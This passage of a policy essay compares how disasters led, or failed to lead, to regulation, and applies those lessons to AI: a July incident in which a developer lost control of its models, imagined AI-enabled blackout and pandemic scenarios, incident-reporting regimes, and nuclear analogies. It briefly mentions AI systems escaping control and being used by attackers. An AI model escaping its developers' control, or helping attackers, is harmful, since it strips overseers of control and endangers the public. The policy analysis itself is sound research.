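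It is also early to judge. Less than five months passed between OpenAI's disclosure in July and the meeting of 3 December. Congress took 22 months to pass its chemical right-to-know law after Bhopal, and 26 months to create the aviation regulator after the Grand Canyon collision. It acted on thalidomide within three months of the *Washington Post*'s story, but Kefauver's bill followed years of hearings. If the new Congress takes up the FRONTIER Act in 2027, the July disclosure may still turn out to have mattered.

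A small incident gives better evidence about institutions than about public anger. This one showed that a developer could lose control of its models without knowing, that federal agencies had few powers designed for such incidents, and that nobody was required to tell the public. None of this depended on how many people were hurt, and the same agencies would respond to a deadly accident next month under mostly the same laws.

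The July incident is much weaker evidence of how voters, insurers and customers would react if thousands of people died. A senator who can safely object to a bill after a theft of test answers might not dare to after a disaster on that scale. Insurers paid no large claims in July, and hospitals and banks saw no patient deaths or emptied accounts that would make them stop using the models.

People may take longer to agree on the cause of a major AI disaster than they did in July. OpenAI accepted responsibility five days after Hugging Face's announcement. A company that might be prosecuted over thousands of deaths would have far more reason to stay quiet or dispute the evidence.

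## Which conditions decide the response, and whether AI meets them

Some disasters have led to strict rules within months and others to very little. A single case can't show why, because accidents differ in dozens of ways, so several researchers have compared many disasters.

### Comparisons of many disasters

The political scientist Thomas Birkland compared how American policy changed after earthquakes and after hurricanes. *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (Birkland, 2005) lists more than a dozen laws and programmes that followed earthquakes between 1933 and 1994. California, for example, required stronger school buildings after an earthquake wrecked schools at Long Beach in 1933, and two of its later laws followed an earthquake in Mexico City. Birkland found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had changed state policy as much as these earthquakes did.

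Congress created a national programme to reduce earthquake damage in 1977 but did nothing similar for wind until 2004. Hurricanes also kill people and flatten towns, so the amount of damage doesn't explain the delay. Birkland attributes much of the difference to experts. Seismologists founded a professional society in 1906, engineers later joined them, and by the 1970s they had allies in the Senate and the White House. At congressional hearings about a particular earthquake or hurricane, witnesses mostly talked about relief money. At hearings not prompted by any one event, earthquake witnesses talked about the national programme, while hurricane witnesses still talked about relief.

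Birkland gives other possible reasons. Earthquakes come without warning, which makes people dread them more, and the big American ones have mostly hit one state. Protection against them relies on engineering, whereas protection against hurricanes often means telling people where they can't build, which is unpopular. Two kinds of disaster are too few to show how much each reason contributed. His book *After Disaster* (1997) also covers oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, he found that officials tended to pay more attention when there was more news coverage and damage, but that the internal politics of each field made a substantial difference.

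*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (2007), by the economist Matthew Kahn, tests whether disasters change how legislators vote. It covers Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl, the toxic waste dump at Love Canal in New York State, and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Kahn collected 380 environmental votes in the House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002, of which 15 were on bills linked to one of these disasters. He compared each member's votes on those bills with the same member's votes on other environmental bills that year. Members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmentalists' side on the bills linked to disasters.

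Kahn's explanation in *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007) is that environmentalists in Congress use a disaster to propose bolder bills, which put off moderates. The sponsors of the 15 bills had taken the environmentalist side in about 73% of all their votes, compared with 57% for other sponsors. But his voting data come from a campaign group's scorecard, which leaves out nearly all unanimous votes. The House and Senate had been deadlocked over an oil-spill liability law since 1975, but after the *Exxon Valdez* spill the House passed its bill by 375 votes to 5. Kahn's result is therefore better evidence about how members fight over the details than about whether Congress acts.

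He also measured how quickly attention fades. *New York Times* coverage of the disasters fell to almost nothing within three years. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in hearings during the Congress that began in 1979, but only three times during the one that began in 1987.

Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, says that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because both the causes and the remedies are complicated. Legislators may pass a law while people are still angry, but officials then have to write and enforce the detailed rules after most people have stopped paying attention. The affected companies have an advantage at that stage because they are still following the process.

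Balleisen co-edited *Policy Shock*, a collection of studies of how rich democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from cosmetic measures to tighter standards and reorganised agencies. He thinks real change is more likely if the government had already worked on reforms that opponents had blocked. It also helps if the harm is severe, with clear victims and villains, people feel that it could happen to them, reformers tell a convincing story about it, and similar disasters keep happening.

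Congress regulated American medical research only after repeated scandals. In 1964 the public learned that doctors in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. Hearings and lawsuits followed, and more hospitals set up review committees. Congress passed a law in 1974, after two more scandals, one over children deliberately infected with hepatitis and the other over Black men doctors had left untreated for syphilis. AI Impacts attributes the law to both later scandals.

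Wiener (2014), another of the editors, suggests in *Recalibrating Risk* that an accident may cause more of a scandal in a society that has grown used to being safe. This may partly explain the uproar when a panel blew off a Boeing in 2024, although nobody died. If he is right, a first serious AI accident might shock people more than the fifth, the opposite of what the point about repetition suggests. Both effects may be real, with the first accident getting the attention and later ones making it harder to dismiss as a fluke.

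### Why famous accidents are a biased sample

People remember Chernobyl and thalidomide partly because so much happened afterwards. Scholars study the disasters that people remember, which makes disasters look more influential than they are. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) say in *Recalibrating risk*, the final chapter of the collection, that they chose cases in which some new regulation typically followed. That is a sensible way to study how regulation changes, but it can't show how often a disaster changes it. They name Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy and American mass shootings as disasters that perhaps produced no significant regulation. The United States also began its programme to reduce acid rain in 1990 without a preceding crisis.

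The bias also affects conclusions about causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 serious accidents happen and that reformers have a proposal ready in 60 cases. Ten accidents lead to a major law, nine of them among those 60. A historian who studied only those ten would find a ready proposal in 90% of cases and might think that having one nearly guarantees success. But only nine of the 60 accidents with a ready proposal led to a major law, or 15%. Without a proposal, the chance was one in 40, or 2.5%. Having a proposal made a major law six times as likely, but most accidents with a ready proposal still didn't lead to one.

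Lists of influential disasters also tend to include changes that were already under way before the event. AI Impacts counts the Vienna Convention, a treaty on protecting the ozone layer, among the results of the discovery of the ozone hole. But governments signed it in March 1985, before British scientists published the discovery in May.

### Two lists of conditions, and two additions

A comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 found five conditions that made an international agreement more likely: an existing trusted institution, a clear cause, harm that crossed borders, aligned interests among the main governments, and a ready solution.

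The ozone hole meets most of these conditions. In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. Manufacturers resisted regulation for about a decade. By the time scientists found the hole, the United Nations Environment Programme was running negotiations and DuPont, the largest manufacturer, was developing alternatives that it could sell. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs worldwide. But scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole, so a strong suspicion can be enough if the remedy is cheap.

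COVID-19 killed far more people, and the World Health Organization already existed. Yet governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in 2025. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States did not join. Mutual suspicion between the United States and China, some of it about the origin of the virus, made cooperation harder.

Four cases are very few for testing five conditions, especially when the conditions overlap. An aligned government, for example, is more likely to accept the evidence about the cause. The list also concerns treaties, whereas a country can change its own law even if the harm doesn't cross a border.

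A 2026 essay that calls for an immediate stop to work on more capable general AI offers another list, of eight criteria an event would have to meet to bring that stop about. The event must be likely to happen, and must happen while there is still time to act. It must be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI and become hostile to further AI development rather than keener on it. Someone must also have a legitimate, well-developed response available. The essay describes it as quite plausible that no event will meet all eight.

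Hostility is on that list because the paper favors a halt. Good rules don't require it, since American aviation companies themselves requested regulation in 1926. Likelihood and timing concern whether a useful warning comes at all, not what people do afterwards. The remaining criteria combine fairly easily with the treaty list. People have to notice the event, agree on its cause and feel threatened by it. A proposal and a capable institution have to exist, and the politics have to allow action.

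The historical cases suggest two more conditions. One is whether the technology has a substitute. Germany could burn coal and gas instead of using uranium, but nobody could replace chemicals. The other is whether a rival industry stands to gain, as fossil-fuel companies did when reactors became unpopular. These two conditions mostly affect whether a disaster leads to a shutdown, and a regulator can improve safety without either of them.

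The table below uses the conditions that differ most between cases. A proposal counts as ready only if someone had worked it out before the event, because it is easy in hindsight to assume that a successful reform was ready beforehand.

| Event | Cause agreed quickly? | Proposal ready beforehand? | Capable institution? | Substitute? | Rivals ready to gain? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
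| *Hindenburg*, 1937 | Broadly | No | Not needed | Yes | Yes | End of passenger airships |
| Sulfanilamide, US, 1937 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Approval of new drugs before sale, 1938 |
| Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Few | New aviation agency, 1958 |
| Thalidomide, US, 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Stricter drug law within months |
| Seveso, 1976 | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | European directive, 1982 |
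| Three Mile Island, US, 1979 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | New safety rules; orders had already dried up |
| Bhopal, response in US | Yes | Yes, on disclosure | Yes | No | No | Disclosure law, 1986; prevention rules in the 1990s |
| Bhopal, response in India | Mostly | Partly | Weak | No | No | New laws, poorly enforced |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Strongly suspected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including CFC makers | Worldwide phase-out |
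| Chernobyl, treaties, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not relevant | Not relevant | Two conventions within five months |
| Mad cow disease, EU, 1996 | Yes, but unrelated to GM crops | Partly | Yes | Yes | Some | Near-moratorium on GM crops |
| Fukushima, Germany, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All reactors closed by 2023 |
| West, Texas, 2013 | Later disputed | No | Yes | No | No | Main new requirements still not in effect |
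| COVID-19, virus research | No | Partly | Weak | Not relevant | No | Little change for five years |

A ready proposal seems to save several years. The treaties that followed Chernobyl came quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published voluntary guidelines on warning neighbouring countries and providing help. The Seveso Directive took six years, which is more typical of a proposal that starts from nothing. Broad existing powers can make up for the lack of a ready proposal. After Three Mile Island, the American regulator could order many changes itself without waiting for Congress.

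The four technologies in the table whose use ended or nearly ended (airships, CFCs, genetically modified crops in Europe and German reactors) all had substitutes. The table is weaker evidence about the effect of rival industries, because the rival is usually the company that sells the substitute. It also can't show how much agreement on the cause matters, because people agreed quickly in nearly every case. West and COVID-19 are the main exceptions, and both had weak results. AI Impacts found no significant change in policy on virus research after COVID-19 by the end of 2023. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a new policy, although the origin of the virus was still in dispute.

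AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the events that increased opposition to genetically modified food in Europe, though the disease had nothing to do with genetic modification. It spread among cattle that ate feed made from other cattle. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose by more than ten percentage points in many European countries. Supermarkets removed the products and several governments banned the crops. The most likely link is that officials had told people beef was safe, so fewer people believed them about the next new food. An AI disaster might similarly turn people against another technology, or a scandal in another field might turn them against AI.

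### Which conditions AI meets now

The United States now has proposals for regulating AI. The FRONTIER Act would require audits and let the government suspend a dangerous model. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) offers a more detailed plan for handling incidents, based on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a leading model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. The developer might argue, for example, that the model can't help an amateur find and exploit software flaws.

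Anything that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, even if it hurt nobody. The developer would have to report it within 24 hours of discovery. A government agency could then examine the model and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. That last power would address the failure before Three Mile Island, when a warning from one plant never reached another.

Like most existing rules, though, Ortega's plan covers only publicly released models. He notes that developers could also write such cases for internal use. Congress could extend the plan to internal use by adding one sentence to the bill, but only if someone noticed the gap before it passed.

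Institutions are a weaker point for AI. The US government's main AI testing office has a small budget and cannot issue binding orders, and AI has no international body comparable to the IAEA. Politicians have mixed interests, since voters in both parties are worried about AI but the White House wants to win an AI race with China.

AI has a substitute to some extent, because most offices worked without chatbots until 2023. This becomes less true each year as companies redesign their work around AI and stop training people to do it the old way. No single large industry would gain from AI's decline as coal did from nuclear power's, though some publishers, artists and trade unions would welcome it. If one developer failed, the obvious winners would be its competitors. On this evidence, an accident is much more likely to ruin a company than to end the industry.

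### A blackout and an epidemic

Two imagined disasters show how much the response depends on the details. In the first, electricity fails across several American states and part of Canada for five days in January. Several hundred people die, many of them from the cold. Investigators find that hackers used AI agents to take over the power companies' control systems.

Everyone would notice a five-day winter blackout at once. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company shut down its fuel pipeline to the south-eastern United States, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved, although the hackers had never touched the pipeline's controls. A 2015 cyberattack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians, but it made little lasting impression outside the security world because the outage lasted only hours. A five-day winter blackout would be far worse than either.

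Investigators would have a reasonable chance of finding out that AI was involved. AI agents work faster than people, and their speed shows up in computer logs. A developer might also find the hackers' requests in its own records. But officials could still blame the hackers or the foreign government behind them, as they did after the Chinese campaign of 2025.

Power companies would probably face new rules first. Within weeks of the Colonial attack, the Transportation Security Administration, which already had authority over pipelines, issued compulsory security directives to their operators. After a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada in 2003, Congress made reliability standards for the grid compulsory in 2005. Similar rules would help against the next attack, but they would not limit what AI models can do. If an AI agent that a power company had bought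 and installed started a blackout, rather than an attack, people would have a product and a manufacturer to blame, and strict rules for developers would be much more likely.

In the other disaster, someone with modest training uses an AI model to help make a new virus, which spreads around the world and kills two million people in a year. This disaster is thousands of times deadlier than the blackout, so if severity decides the response, it should lead to much stronger rules on AI.

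If someone made a virus with a chatbot's help, investigators might never find out that AI was involved. Scientists still don't know where the 1918 influenza pandemic began, and a virus carries no mark showing that its maker consulted a chatbot. The developer might have deleted the conversations, since it would have had no special reason to keep them if its safeguards had failed to recognise the requests as dangerous. The person might also have divided the work among several accounts and models, or used a downloaded model that kept no central record.

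Even if AI's role in the pandemic became known, the reaction might favour AI, because researchers would be using it to design vaccines and track the disease. Governments would have hospitals to run and would turn first to pandemic plans, such as stockpiling masks and monitoring waste water. These measures are useful, and the world has done too little of them since COVID-19, but they would not change the AI models.

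The anthrax letters of 2001 are some evidence against this prediction. They killed five people, and the FBI didn't name a culprit until 2008, yet Congress tightened the rules on who could handle dangerous germs in 2002. Politicians can act without knowing who carried out an attack if they know roughly what made it possible, and scientists had traced the anthrax fairly early to a strain common in American laboratories. The government also spent billions of dollars on research into such germs, which gave more people access to them. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory, so this spending may have increased the original danger.

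The blackout would therefore probably lead to faster rules, and the epidemic to a larger but less focused response. The response to the epidemic could change if police arrested the maker of the virus and found a record of an AI model's advice on his laptop. Anyone could then understand the cause, and the developer could hardly survive. A law requiring developers to keep records for longer would make such a discovery more likely, but it would not help with downloaded models and would worry people who care about privacy.

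### How AI differs from reactors

A government can end the danger of a meltdown at a reactor by closing it and removing its fuel, but it can't recall copies of a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Many proposals for AI therefore focus on advanced chips, which are physical, expensive and made by few companies, and treat them much as nuclear treaties treat uranium.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews this idea and others from 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would find them harder to detect than nuclear material. Published model weights have no real nuclear equivalent, and they could undermine controls on chips. One of the reviewed works argues, however, that inspectors could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before if researchers develop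 the methods in time. Controls on chips would help most if the disaster came from a model that few people had copied.

The rivalry between the United States and China makes it harder to agree on anything that would slow both countries down. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The two countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, after both had built large arsenals and each had an interest in keeping others from getting nuclear weapons. One of the studies in Hatz's review concludes that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

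That is a good reason to doubt that one disaster would produce a worldwide limit on AI, but a weaker reason to doubt a narrow agreement. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed the conventions on nuclear accidents in 1986, during an arms race. A treaty requiring countries to warn each other when an AI system escapes control or attacks foreign computers would be a small burden on them and would not determine which of them leads in AI.

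AI also changes much faster than reactors do. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island ran for about 34 years after it restarted in 1985, so a rule that took six years to write could still make it safer. An AI model that caused a disaster in 2027 would probably be obsolete by 2028. Rules about a particular model or a fixed test score would soon be outdated, while duties to report incidents and admit inspectors would last longer. But speed also helps, because a developer can change a model on its own servers for every customer in a day, whereas Boeing needed 20 months to get the 737 MAX back into service in the United States.

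Unlike reactors, AI can also help defend people against its misuse, which weakens the pressure for a halt. Ukraine's General Staff says ground robots have reduced casualties by up to 30%, which gives armies a further reason to keep AI. People who see robots destroyed in place of their soldiers will probably want more robots. An army would be especially unwilling to give up AI if its enemy had just used it.

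### How far to trust the nuclear comparison

Hatz disagrees with critics of the nuclear comparison, who usually list these differences and conclude that it is useless. She finds that most of the works don't try to copy nuclear policy directly. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe the competition between countries more precisely. Others use history as a warning, or to show that governments once seriously discussed ideas as radical as giving up their most powerful technology. None of these uses requires AI to closely resemble a bomb or a reactor.

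She is right about that, but a forecast needs the cases to be more alike than a warning does. If the Baruch Plan failed because it looked unfair, people designing an AI treaty can learn to avoid the same mistake. It doesn't follow that governments would respond to an AI disaster as they did to Chernobyl. Hatz also repeats a more basic warning from the works she reviewed, that nuclear history happened only once and nobody can rerun it with one thing changed.

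Most of the works concern weapons and treaties. Research that draws on the regulation of civilian reactors is newer, and Hatz describes it as quite optimistic about adapting proven methods. Selection may partly explain the optimism, since researchers looking for a model naturally choose regulators that seem to have worked.

The comparison is probably more reliable for predicting how people would respond than for predicting whether governments could physically control AI. Voters, journalists and legislators would respond to an AI disaster much as they did to Three Mile Island, though the parties and media would be different. Agencies would still need money and legal powers. But nothing in the history of reactors shows whether a government can control something dangerous that fits on a hard drive. The long and mostly unsuccessful effort to stop people from copying music and films may be a better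 guide to that.
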